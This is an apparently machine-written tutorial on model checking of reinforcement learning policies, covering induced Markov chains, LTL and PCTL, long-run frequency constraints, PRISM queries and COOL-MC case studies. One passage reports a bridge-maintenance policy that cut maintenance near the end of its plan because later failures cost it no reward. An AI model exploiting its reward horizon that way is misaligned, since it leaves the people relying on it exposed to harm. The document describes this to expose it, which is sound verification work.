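# Verifying reinforcement learning agents against temporal-logic and long-run requirements with product Markov chains

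## The agent, its environment and the Markov chain they form

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and gradually learns behaviour that earns more reward. Training produces a policy, the agent's rule for choosing its next action. A policy can earn plenty of reward and still occasionally enter dangerous situations or neglect a place it was meant to watch. Verification checks for such failures by calculation rather than observation, which requires a model of the environment with known probabilities. A fixed policy acting in such a model forms a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Requirements on the agent then become questions about the chain, such as how probable it is that a run reaches a bad state or what share of its time the chain spends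 in a good one.

The object being verified is therefore a pair, one finished policy and one model. The calculation is the same whether the policy came from reinforcement learning or another source, and *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) applies it to policies that language models write.

The object to verify is the Markov chain that the policy and its environment form together, although a large literature verifies neural networks on their own. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise checks from multi-step ones. A step-wise check ignores the environment and establishes, for example, that a robot's network never picks "forward" when its sensors show an obstacle straight ahead, for any sensor reading within some margin of error. Step-wise methods are the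 most mature, but a policy can pass at every step and still violate safety over a long run, because errors compound. Multi-step checks analyse the policy and its environment together. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) points out that two policies with identical Markov chains are therefore observationally indistinguishable. Verification on the chain cannot distinguish them, even though their networks may have quite different weights.

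These results depend on the model, which the calculation itself does not test. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained an agent to schedule maintenance for three bridges and computed a 3.5% probability of a safety violation over twenty years, where the theoretical minimum is 0%. The comparison helps assess the policy but is little evidence about real bridges, because Gross made up the transition probabilities and deterioration rates, and warns readers about the absolute figures for that reason. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), whose model clusters intensive-care patients into some 700 states, similarly cautions that a policy that meets its requirements in the model may not meet them in a real clinic.

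### The model and the policy

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verification program Storm, defines an MDP as a tuple $(S, s_0, Act, P, AP, L)$, where $S$ is a finite set of states, $s_0$ is the initial state and $Act$ is a finite set of actions. The transition function $P$ gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that taking an available action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $AP$ is a finite set of labels, which are basic facts such as "danger" that are true or false in each state, and $L$ assigns to each state the labels that are true in it.

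An MDP with three states is large enough to show how the whole method works and small enough to check by hand. Its labels, home, tool and danger, come from a nine-state grid world in Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications*, where an agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. The smaller agent starts at home and has a choice only there:

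| State | Action | Next: home | Next: tool | Next: danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | direct | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| home | careful | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| tool | return | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| danger | return | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each state is labelled with its own name, though in a bigger model many states can share a label. Requirements refer to the labels. On the direct route, the agent finds the tool half the time and runs into danger one time in ten. The careful route has no danger, but an agent that always takes it needs five attempts on average to find the tool.

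A policy determines how the agent chooses its actions. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, classify policies by their use of randomisation and memory. A deterministic policy picks one action with certainty, while a randomised policy picks according to a probability distribution over the available actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. A policy with memory can also depend on the past, and its memory is finite if a fixed number of modes is enough to record the relevant history.

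The three-state agent has exactly two deterministic, memoryless policies, "always direct" and "always careful". Tossing a coin at home to choose between direct and careful gives a randomised policy. "Careful until the first visit to the tool, direct from then on" is deterministic and needs two modes, one before that visit and one after. A rule such as "direct whenever past visits to the tool outnumber past visits to danger by more than ten to one" needs an unbounded counter, so no finite set of modes can implement it. A trained network that receives only the current state is a memoryless policy, however many layers it has.

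### Fixing the policy

While the choice at home is open, "how probable is danger at the next step?" has no answer. It is 0.1 under one action and 0 under the other. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, put the general point this way: a probability space over runs exists only after something has resolved every choice. The policy does that. If $\sigma(a \mid s)$ is the probability with which a memoryless policy $\sigma$ picks action $a$ in state $s$, then the induced Markov chain moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

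$$P_\sigma(s,s') = \sum_{a} \sigma(a \mid s)\, P(s,a,s').$$

For a deterministic policy the sum has one term, and building the chain amounts to copying the row of the chosen action. With the states in the order home, tool, danger, "always direct" and "always careful" give

$$P_{\text{direct}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.5 & 0.1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{careful}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

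Each row of the transition matrix corresponds to a present state, each column to a next state, and every row sums to 1. Actions no longer appear. Volk and colleagues note that a Markov chain is an MDP with one choice per state.

When the policy is randomised, the chain's probabilities combine the randomness of the environment with that of the policy, as in the definition in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). An agent that goes direct with probability $p$ and careful otherwise has the home row $(0.8 - 0.4p,\; 0.2 + 0.3p,\; 0.1p)$. For a fair coin this is $(0.6, 0.35, 0.05)$. The chain does not record how the coin and the environment each contributed to the 0.05.

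When a policy has memory, the current state no longer determines the next action. Forejt and colleagues and *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) both use a general construction in which the states of the induced chain are finite histories. This chain is infinite because histories can be arbitrarily long. If the policy has finitely many modes, merging all histories that end in the same state and leave the policy in the same mode gives a finite chain, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a policy mode. Forejt and colleagues also include the last action, which is unnecessary for requirements on state labels.

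Take "careful until the first visit to the tool, direct from then on". The agent can reach four pairs: (home, before), (home, after), (tool, after) and (danger, after). In that order the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.5 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Home appears twice, once with the careful row and once with the direct row. The pair (danger, before) is missing because the careful route never leads to danger. We combine an automaton for a temporal formula with the chain in the same way that we pair states with a finite memory here.

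### Runs and their probabilities

A run is an infinite sequence of states in which every step has positive probability. Replacing each state with its set of labels gives the labelled run, and temporal formulas are statements about labelled runs.

Probabilities for infinite runs are built from the probabilities of their finite beginnings. The probability that a run begins with a given sequence of states is the product of the transition probabilities along that sequence. Under "always direct", a run begins home, tool, home, danger with probability $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. A single infinite run usually has probability zero, even if each of its transitions is possible. For example, the run that alternates between home and tool forever has probability $\lim_{n\to\infty} 0.5^n = 0$.

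So the theory measures sets of runs. Every finite beginning stands for the set of all runs that share it, and these sets fix the probabilities of the more complicated ones. Suppose someone wants the probability that the "always direct" agent meets danger within three steps. Four beginnings lead to a first meeting in that time, and no run has two of them:

- home, danger: 0.1
- home, home, danger: $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$
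- home, home, home, danger: $0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.016$
- home, tool, home, danger: 0.05

The total is 0.206. Requirements without a deadline lead to infinite sums. Under "always careful", the agent eventually finds the tool with probability $\sum_{n \ge 0} 0.8^n \times 0.2 = 1$. One run still stays at home forever, but its probability is 0. Vardi (1985) showed in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* that the set of runs satisfying a temporal formula always has a well-defined probability.

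In practice, programs such as Storm solve for the probability on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, instead of adding up the probabilities of beginnings of runs. A simulation estimates the probability from a sample of runs.

### Recurrent classes

A state is recurrent if the chain can return to it from every state reachable from it, and transient otherwise. A recurrent class is a set of states that can all reach one another and that the chain cannot leave. Computer scientists call it a bottom strongly connected component of the graph that has an arrow wherever the transition matrix has a positive entry. The recurrent classes depend only on which entries are zero, so a standard graph search can find them all in time proportional to the size of the graph.

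Etessami states in *Analysis of Probabilistic Processes and Automata Theory* that a run of a finite chain enters some recurrent class with probability 1 and never leaves it. In a chain with $n$ states, some path of at most $n-1$ steps leads from each transient state into a recurrent class. So there is a fixed $q > 0$ such that, from any state, the chain is in a recurrent class within $n-1$ steps with probability at least $q$. The probability that it is still outside every recurrent class after $k(n-1)$ steps is therefore at most $(1-q)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows. Once inside a class, the chain visits every state of it again and again. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) combines these two facts in the statement that, with probability 1, the states that occur infinitely often on a run form exactly one recurrent class.

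Under "always direct", all three states are recurrent and form a single class. Under "always careful", the recurrent class consists of home and tool. Danger is transient because it leads to home but cannot be reached from home. Under the policy with two modes, (home, before) is transient and the other three pairs form the recurrent class, so in the long run this agent behaves exactly like "always direct", however cautiously it began.

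All of these chains are unichains, which have one recurrent class and possibly some transient states. A chain with several recurrent classes is a multichain. Velasquez and colleagues give a minimal example in which a first state leads to one trap with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.4, and each trap leads only to itself. On average the chain spends 60% of its time in the first trap, but each individual run spends practically all its time in one trap or the other. A guarantee about long-run behaviour has to account for this difference between the average and individual runs, which is why the unichain condition is so common in work on long-run frequencies.

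For the three-state agent, every memoryless policy gives a unichain, because the agent can return to home from every state. A policy with memory may not. Suppose the agent goes direct until it first leaves home, then stays direct forever if it found the tool or turns careful forever if it met danger. The chain of pairs now has two recurrent classes, and the agent ends up in one or the other depending on its first trip.

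### Checking and synthesis

Checking determines whether a given policy's chain meets a requirement, while synthesis starts from the MDP and looks for a policy whose chain does. In the literature, "verifying an MDP" often means something stronger than either. For Kwiatkowska and colleagues, an MDP satisfies a requirement only if every policy meets it. This definition is right when the open choices belong to an adversary or to parts of the system that nobody controls.

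Suppose the agent's probability of being in danger after its first step must be at most 0.05. The "always direct" policy fails because its probability is 0.1. "Always careful" passes with 0, and the fair coin passes with exactly 0.05. The MDP as a whole fails because it passes only if every policy meets the requirement. Synthesis succeeds and may return any policy that chooses direct on the first step with probability at most one half.

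Results over all policies also help in judging a single policy. Gross's 3.5% would be hard to interpret without the minimum of 0%, and *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* likewise uses the best achievable probabilities as its reference. Synthesis produces the best policy directly, but *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* gives model size as the main reason to train one instead. Exact synthesis has to handle the choices in the full MDP and becomes infeasible as the number of states explodes, while checking a given policy needs only the states it reaches.

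### Origins

Pnueli (1977) introduced temporal logic to computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, to reason about programs that are not meant to halt, such as operating systems. He concentrated on properties that hold throughout an execution and on events that must eventually follow others, and he noted that his framework also covers programs that drive robots. Vardi extended the verification of temporal formulas to programs that make random choices, modelling them as Markov chains with extra states in which a "scheduler", or policy, picks the next transition. Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, based the approach on an automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying a given formula. Vardi's general method of 1985 took triply exponential time in the worst case. In 1995 Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity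 of Probabilistic Verification*, showed that checking whether a formula holds with probability 1 on a plain Markov chain takes time linear in the chain and exponential in the formula. Computing the exact probability takes time polynomial in the chain. With a scheduler, the time is doubly exponential in the formula, and they proved that this is unavoidable in general. These bounds are more practical than they sound, since programs tend to be large and formulas short. Verification of learned policies came much later. Bacci and Parker were verifying randomised ones by 2020, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024). In 2022 Gros and colleagues let a trained network choose the actions in simulated runs of an MDP and drew statistical conclusions from the sample, a method that *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based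 Policies* (2023) describes. Also in 2022, Gross, Jansen and colleagues, in *COOL-MC*, connected reinforcement learning to Storm, so that a trained network could be checked numerically like any other policy.

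## Writing requirements as temporal formulas and long-run frequencies

Verification uses temporal formulas to express requirements about the order of events on a run, such as "the agent should find the tool before it meets danger." It uses bounds on long-run frequencies for requirements about proportions, such as "the agent should spend a quarter of its time at the tool," where the order of events does not matter.

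### Linear temporal logic

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of one infinite labelled run. Křetínský, in *LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis*, builds all formulas from five forms:

$$\varphi ::= p \;\mid\; \varphi \wedge \varphi \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; X\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi\, U\, \varphi$$

Here $p$ is a label, $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". Number the positions of a run 0, 1, 2 and so on. Then:

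- $p$ holds at position $i$ if the state there carries the label $p$.
- $X\varphi$ ("next") holds at $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at $i+1$.
- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ ("until") holds at $i$ if $\psi$ holds at some position $j \ge i$ and $\varphi$ holds at every position from $i$ up to $j-1$.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. Two abbreviations are especially common in practice. $F\varphi$ ("eventually") stands for $\text{true}\,U\,\varphi$, and $G\varphi$ ("always") stands for $\neg F \neg\varphi$. A formula with no temporal operator depends only on the first state. Every run of the example agent starts at home, so it satisfies the formula "home" wherever the agent goes afterwards.

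Four formulas cover most of what people want from an agent like this one.

The formula **¬danger U tool** ("no danger before the tool") requires the agent to reach the tool eventually and to stay out of danger until then. A run that begins home, home, tool, danger satisfies it, because the formula sets no condition after the first visit to the tool. A run that begins home, danger, home, tool violates it. So does the run that stays at home forever, which avoids danger but never reaches the tool. With the weaker operator $W$ ("weak until"), the formula ¬danger W tool also accepts that run, because it means (¬danger U tool) or G ¬danger.

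The formula **G ¬danger** ("never danger") holds on every run of the "always careful" policy. Under "always direct" it holds with probability 0, because the agent keeps returning home and each step from there has a 10% risk of danger.

**G F tool** means that the agent visits the tool infinitely often. F tool means that the agent is at the tool now or will be later, and G requires this at every position. Both policies satisfy the formula with probability 1 because the tool belongs to the recurrent class of each chain.

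**F G home**, "eventually always home", swaps the two operators of G F home and means that from some position on the agent never leaves home. Both actions at home lead away with probability at least 0.2, so the formula has probability 0 under every policy. Every run still satisfies G F home, because the tool and danger both lead directly back to home.

### Safety, liveness and time

G ¬danger is a safety property because any run that violates it does so after finitely many steps, and no continuation can then satisfy it. G F tool and G F home are liveness properties because any finite beginning can be extended to a run that satisfies them. ¬danger U tool combines both kinds, since it is equivalent to (¬danger W tool) ∧ F tool, where the weak until is a safety property and F tool is a liveness property.

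A single entry in a log of the agent's behaviour can show that G ¬danger is false, but no log can show that G F tool is false, because the tool may still appear at the next step even after a million steps without it. A calculation on the chain can decide whether each formula holds.

LTL specifies the order of events but not the time between them. In Křetínský's example, the requirement that a grant follows every request doesn't specify when the grant comes. G F tool holds whether the agent visits the tool every second step or once every million steps. The next operator, X, can count steps, so "the tool within two steps" becomes tool ∨ X tool ∨ X X tool. Such formulas soon get clumsy, and verification programs offer a separate notation for deadlines.

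### Adding a probability

Some runs of a policy's chain may satisfy a formula while others violate it, so a requirement on the agent also sets a probability threshold, as in "¬danger U tool with probability at least 0.9". The "always careful" policy meets this requirement because it satisfies the formula with probability 1. The "always direct" policy fails because, when it leaves home, it goes to the tool five times as often as to danger, so it reaches the tool first with probability 5/6, or about 0.83.

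Requiring a formula to hold with probability 1 can be weaker than requiring it to hold on every run. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, shows that the two requirements differ for "eventually" but are equivalent for "always". Under "always careful", the only run that violates F tool is the one that never leaves home, which has probability 0. Any run that violates G ¬danger reaches danger after finitely many steps, and that finite beginning has positive probability, so the probability of G ¬danger would be below 1.

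### PCTL and ω-regular properties

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts probability bounds inside the formula. Its formulas are true or false of states, not runs. Each temporal operator must appear directly inside a probability operator $P$, which bounds the probability that a run starting in that state satisfies the temporal property.

This restriction rules out some requirements that LTL can state. Consider

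$$P_{\ge 0.6}\,[\,\neg\text{danger}\;U\;(\text{tool} \wedge XX\,\text{tool})\,],$$

which requires that, with probability at least 0.6, the agent finds the tool, returns home and finds it again at once, all before the first danger. (Strictly, the formula stops guarding against danger at the first of these two visits, but the only state between them is home.) Under "always direct", the probability $x$ of the formula inside the brackets satisfies $x = 0.4x + 0.5\,(0.5 + 0.4x)$, so $x = 0.625$ and the policy passes.

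PCTL does not allow the bare $XX$ tool. The closest PCTL formula gives each $X$ its own probability bound, which makes the inner part either true or false at the tool state. The whole until formula then has probability 5/6 if the inner part is true and 0 if it is false, so no choice of inner bounds produces 0.625.

PCTL can in turn state requirements that LTL cannot, such as

$$P_{\ge 1}\,[\,G\,(\text{home} \rightarrow P_{\ge 0.8}[\neg\text{danger}\;U\;\text{tool}])\,].$$

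This means that whenever the agent is at home, its chance of reaching the tool before danger is at least 0.8. "Always direct" satisfies this requirement, since its 5/6 chance exceeds 0.8. An LTL formula describes a single run, which contains no information about how probable the alternatives were.

Nesting lets PCTL express some repeated behaviour too. For example, $P_{\ge 1}[G\,P_{\ge 1}[F\,\text{tool}]]$ holds exactly when G F tool has probability 1. Katoen gives an algorithm that checks a PCTL formula one subformula at a time. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the chain and linear in the size of the formula.

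An ω-regular property is any set of labelled runs that a finite automaton can recognise, for instance by visiting an accepting state infinitely often. Every LTL formula defines an ω-regular property, but LTL cannot express some of these properties, such as "the tool appears at every even position, with no condition on the odd ones".

### Bounds on long-run frequencies

Let $\pi(s)$ be the long-run frequency of state $s$, the share of time steps that the chain spends there as the number of steps grows without limit. Velasquez and colleagues define a steady-state constraint by a label $a$ and an interval $[l,u]$. A chain satisfies the constraint if

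$$l \;\le \sum_{s\,:\,a \in L(s)} \pi(s) \;\le\; u.$$

The sum runs over all states with the label, so the constraint limits their total but not how the time is divided among them.

Under some policies with unbounded memory the share of time never settles, and $\pi(s)$ does not exist. Křetínský covers this case with a slightly more general definition. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the label holds at step $t$. The constraint then requires

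$$l \le \liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \quad\text{and}\quad \limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \le u.$$

The average need not converge, but its long-run fluctuations must stay within the interval. Both definitions average over runs, so in a multichain the frequencies of a single run may fall outside the interval.

A state may carry several labels, so the frequencies of different labels need not add up to 1. They do in the three-state example, because each state's only label is its own name. Requiring at least 25% for the tool therefore also limits home to at most 75%.

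### PRISM notation

PRISM, a widely used program for probabilistic verification, has an operator for each kind of requirement. Its manual, *Property Specification*, describes P for probabilities of path properties, S for long-run frequencies and R for expected rewards.

| Requirement | Notation |
|---|---|
| No danger before the tool, with probability at least 0.9 | `P>=0.9 [ !"danger" U "tool" ]` |
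| The probability of visiting the tool again and again | `P=? [ G F "tool" ]` |
| The tool within five steps, with probability at least 0.9 | `P>=0.9 [ F<=5 "tool" ]` |
| At least 25% of the time at the tool | `S>=0.25 [ "tool" ]` |
| At most six steps on average to reach the tool | `R{"steps"}<=6 [ F "tool" ]` |
| A long-run average reward of at least 0.25 | `R{"finds"}>=0.25 [ S ]` |

A query with a bound returns yes or no, while one with `=?` returns the number. A steady-state constraint with both a lower and an upper bound needs two S lines, one for each bound.

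The user defines the reward structures named in braces. If "steps" gives a reward of 1 for every step, "always careful" meets the six-step limit, since it needs five steps on average. If "finds" gives 1 at the tool and 0 elsewhere, the long-run average reward equals the long-run frequency of the tool, so the last line of the table means the same as the S line. Křetínský uses this equivalence to handle frequencies and rewards with one method.

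The meaning of a property depends on the model. On a Markov chain, `P>=0.9` means that the probability is at least 0.9 under the policy that produced the chain. On an MDP, it means that this holds under every policy, and to ask whether it holds under some policy, the user wraps the property in `multi(...)`. PRISM accepts the S operator only for Markov chains, so users can check a finished policy with it but not search for one. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2024) extends the notation so that a single query on an MDP can combine all three operators. In the paper's example, an agent must collect a watering can before it enters any burning cell, spend at least 25% of its time at home and, within those limits, put out fires as often as possible.

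### Why neither kind replaces the other

G F tool requires the agent to keep visiting the tool, but the visits can become so rare that their long-run frequency is zero. Křetínský shows this with a two-state example, and the same construction works here if the agent gets a third action at home, "wait", which keeps it there with certainty. Suppose at step $n$ the agent chooses careful with probability $1/n$ and waits otherwise. The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, so with probability 1 the visits to the tool never stop. However, the agent makes only about three visits in its first million steps, and the long-run frequency of the tool is 0.

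This policy needs unbounded memory because it has to know the step number. A trained agent has finite memory, and in a finite chain every state visited infinitely often has a positive long-run frequency, but that frequency can be arbitrarily small. For example, an agent that waits at home except for one careful attempt in a million steps satisfies G F tool with probability 1 and is at the tool for about one step in five million. Excluding this agent requires a lower bound on the frequency, such as 25%.

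Frequency constraints, by contrast, cannot rule out every visit to a state. A limit of 5% on danger allows infinitely many visits, and even a limit of 0% allows any finite number, since finitely many steps don't affect a long-run average. Frequency constraints also don't capture the order of events. The policies "careful until the first visit to the tool, direct from then on" and "always direct" have the same long-run frequencies because they end up behaving identically, so no set of steady-state constraints can separate them. However, the first satisfies ¬danger U tool with probability 1, and the second with probability 5/6.

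### Common mistakes

A verification program checks the formula it receives, whether or not that formula expresses what its writer meant. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a roboticist's talk on LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The study tested students in an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. When translating English into LTL, the researchers got 28% of their answers wrong and the students 47%. Reading formulas was easier, with error rates of 15% for researchers and 23 to 24% for students. The researchers wrote only 58 formulas, which is a small sample, but the test sentences were also much simpler than most real requirements.

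The most common error in writing requirements as formulas was leaving out G. Suppose the requirement is that danger never lasts longer than one step, written G (danger → X home). Without G, the implication applies only at the first state. The agent starts at home, where there is no danger, so the implication is true and the check returns probability 1 for any policy in any model with that initial state.

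Even with the G in place, an implication can hold because its trigger never occurs. The policy "always careful" never reaches danger, so it satisfies both G (danger → X home) and G (danger → X ¬home) with probability 1, and neither result is evidence about what follows danger. Checking `P=? [ F "danger" ]` reveals the problem by returning 0. An absent trigger is good if the trigger is a hazard, but it is a warning sign if the trigger is something that should happen, such as a user request. This mistake is easier to make in the current version of PRISM, which checks a line such as `"ready" => P>=1 [ F "done" ]` only in the initial state unless the user adds a filter. Older versions checked it in every state, so an old file can now pass just because "ready" is false at the start.

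Labels that miss the hazard are harder to detect. If a dangerous state lacks the label "danger", G ¬danger can have probability 1 even though the agent visits that state every day. Counting or listing the states that carry each label catches the simplest cases, such as a misspelt condition that no state meets. Sometimes a later part of the task reveals the error. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes an agent that must cross a middle region to reach a goal, where the label for that region also covers a trap with no way out. The agent can satisfy the first half of the task by entering the trap, but it then fails the second half, and the low success rate there reveals the error. If the task ended at the middle region, entering the trap would count as success. The paper's program examines the failed runs and removes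 the trap from the labelled region.

Another mistake is to write "eventually" when the requirement is meant to have a deadline. F tool has probability 1 under both "always direct" and "always careful", so it does not distinguish the two policies. With a deadline of five steps, the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.67, respectively.

People also misread the until operator. In the reading test, half of one group of students and nine of eleven in another read $U$ as the weak until $W$, which does not require the second event to happen. An agent that waits at home forever satisfies ¬danger W tool with probability 1 and ¬danger U tool with probability 0.

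An extra operator can do as much harm as a missing one. Greenman and colleagues often saw formulas of the form (G red) U ¬red, which no run starting in a red state can satisfy. In PRISM, G binds more tightly than U, so `G !"danger" U "tool"` requires the agent, which starts at home, to avoid danger forever. Under "always direct", the extra G lowers the result from 0.83 to 0. An unexpected 0 is easy to notice, but a formula that is too weak is harder to catch because it returns the 1 its author hoped for.

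### Three requirements for the example agent

The three-state agent has to meet the following requirements:

- **Tool before danger:** `P>=0.9 [ !"danger" U "tool" ]`
- **Enough time at the tool:** `S>=0.25 [ "tool" ]`
- **Little time in danger:** `S<=0.05 [ "danger" ]`

"Always careful" avoids danger altogether, but it spends too little time at the tool, only one step for every five at home. "Always direct" visits the tool more often but fails the requirement to reach it before danger. An agent that meets all three requirements must combine the two routes.

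## Building the Markov chain from a trained policy

For the three-state agent, we could copy the Markov chain row by row from the table of actions. A trained network has no such table, so we can only find its action in a state by feeding it that state, and a realistic model has thousands or millions of states. COOL-MC, the program that connects reinforcement learning to the model checker Storm, therefore explores the model from its initial state and queries the policy at each state it reaches.

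### The construction step by step

The inputs are a model of the environment in PRISM's language, a trained policy and a property to check. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* sets out the procedure:

1. Begin with the initial state.
2. Skip the state if the chain already contains it, or if it no longer matters for the property.
3. Otherwise, add the state to the chain and attach its labels.
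4. Feed the state to the policy and read off the action.
5. Look up every next state that has positive probability under this action, and add these transitions to the chain.
6. Repeat from step 2 for each of these next states.
7. When no new states appear, pass the chain to Storm.

Under the "always careful" policy, exploration starts at home, where the policy picks careful. For this action, the model gives home (probability 0.8) and tool (probability 0.2) as successors. Home is already in the chain, so only tool is added. Tool's only action leads back home, so exploration ends. The chain has two states because exploration never reaches danger. Under "always direct", the first query returns both tool and danger, so the chain has all three states.

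The policy answers once per state, so a finite model needs finitely many queries.

### Why reachable states are enough

The exploration follows every transition of positive probability, so no run from this initial state visits an unexplored state. Unexplored states therefore have zero long-run frequency in these runs and don't affect the probability of any formula.

How a policy acts in the states it reaches can matter far more than how well it chooses on average across all states. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, language models wrote the weights of small networks that drive a taxi. Two networks picked an optimal action in only 39% of the taxi model's states, yet completed both of the taxi's jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes did no harm on the runs that occur. Another picked an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met a requirement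 about fuel reserves with probability 0.

The same study shows that a result covering only reachable states may not hold when the task is extended. All six taxi networks completed two jobs with probability 1, but when the task was extended to three jobs, two of them completed it with probability 0. They failed in states that come after the second job, which the first check did not cover.

Step 2 shrinks the chain further because exploration can stop wherever the property is already decided. In the bridge-maintenance study, the full MDP has 156,579 states. Gross needed 27,856 of them to compute the probability that a bridge fails, but only 5,174 for the probability that one reaches poor condition, which happens earlier.

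A chain built to check one property may be wrong for another. When we check "no danger before the tool" for the policy "always direct", exploration stops at both tool and danger and treats them as final. In this shortened chain, the agent reaches the tool and stays there forever with probability 5/6. The real agent leaves the tool after every visit, so it can't spend more than half its time there. Long-run frequencies must therefore be computed on the chain that includes every reachable state.

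### Why the network's architecture does not matter

COOL-MC uses the policy only as a function from states to actions and never inspects its weights. Methods that check a network one decision at a time usually translate its layers into mathematical constraints, which becomes harder as the network grows. With COOL-MC, a larger network only makes each query to the policy slower. The same procedure works for a decision tree, a network with four layers of 512 neurons or a language model with billions of weights.

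### Randomised policies

For a randomised policy, the exploration has to follow every action with positive probability and weight the transitions by those probabilities. The first version of COOL-MC kept only the most likely action in each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* compared this simplification with the full construction on three games. The results agreed in two of them. In the third, Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall while objects fall, the probability of a collision was 0 with the simplification and 1 with the full construction.

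For example, suppose the three-state agent chooses careful with probability 0.9 and direct with probability 0.1. If we keep only its most likely action, it always chooses careful and never reaches danger. The original agent reaches danger on 1% of its steps from home, so it eventually reaches danger with probability 1.

The full construction can be slow and produce a large chain. Trained networks often give every action at least a tiny probability, so the exploration reaches every state that any policy could reach. In all three games, the randomised policy's chain had as many states as the full MDP. In the game Avoidance, where an agent dodges two moving obstacles, the chain grew from 625 states to 15,625, and the time rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes.

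### Observations that differ from states

A policy often receives something other than the state itself. The sepsis model numbers its states, while the policy receives 47 clinical measurements for each one. If $O(s)$ is the observation in state $s$, a deterministic policy $\pi$ gives the chain

$$P_\pi(s,s') = P(s,\, \pi(O(s)),\, s').$$

The chain's states are still the environment's states. If two states give the policy the same observation, it takes the same action in both, but the transitions out of them can differ.

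This separation makes it possible to change what the policy observes without changing the environment. Gross altered the bridge policy's observations so that they always indicated the last four years of its twenty-year plan. The probability of a bridge failure rose from 3.5% to 7.5%. The policy had learned to cut back on maintenance near the end of the plan, because failures after the plan ends don't reduce its reward.

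### Policies with memory

For a policy with memory, the exploration starts from the initial pair of environment state and memory mode, and each step updates both. With $k$ modes, the chain has at most $k$ times as many states as the model. COOL-MC accepts only memoryless policies, so users must encode the relevant history in the model's states, which enlarges the model in the same way.

Recurrent networks are harder to handle. Their memory is a list of real numbers, and nearly every history can produce a different list, so the exploration may never end. A language model that rereads its whole conversation before each action has the same problem, because the conversation keeps growing.

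### Continuous inputs

Positions, speeds and temperatures vary continuously, so a program cannot list all their values. The simplest solution is to divide the range into cells and use one point to represent each cell. Storm's result is then correct for the simplified model, but the policy may act differently at other points in the cell.

A more careful method accounts for every point in a region of inputs. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Bacci and Parker (2022) analysed the network over whole regions and replaced each transition probability with an interval wide enough to cover all the points in the region. The resulting bounds hold for the original continuous system, but the method has to look inside the network, so the network's size matters again.

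### Sepsis treatment

The ICU-Sepsis model comes from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. It has 716 states for clusters of similar patients, plus an initial state that distributes new patients among them. Each of the 25 actions pairs one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

The model is small enough for Storm to analyse every possible policy. The best policy gives a survival probability of 0.8751 and the worst gives 0.633, so treatment decisions can change the probability of survival in the model by about 24 percentage points.

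*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* then trained a network and built its Markov chain. All 717 states remained reachable, but the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045. The network's survival probability was 0.8751, equal to the optimum. Matching the optimum is less impressive here because the network first learned to imitate Storm's optimal policy, and a safeguard replaced every suboptimal action during further training.

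With probability 0.216, a patient survives without the policy ever giving fluids or vasopressors, and with probability 0.541, the policy at some point gives the maximum dose of fluid without vasopressors. To find out which measurements most affect the policy's choices, the study shuffled the values of one measurement at a time and recorded how often the action changed. The fluid dose of the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states. The policy seems to continue or adjust the last dose more than it responds to the patient's condition.

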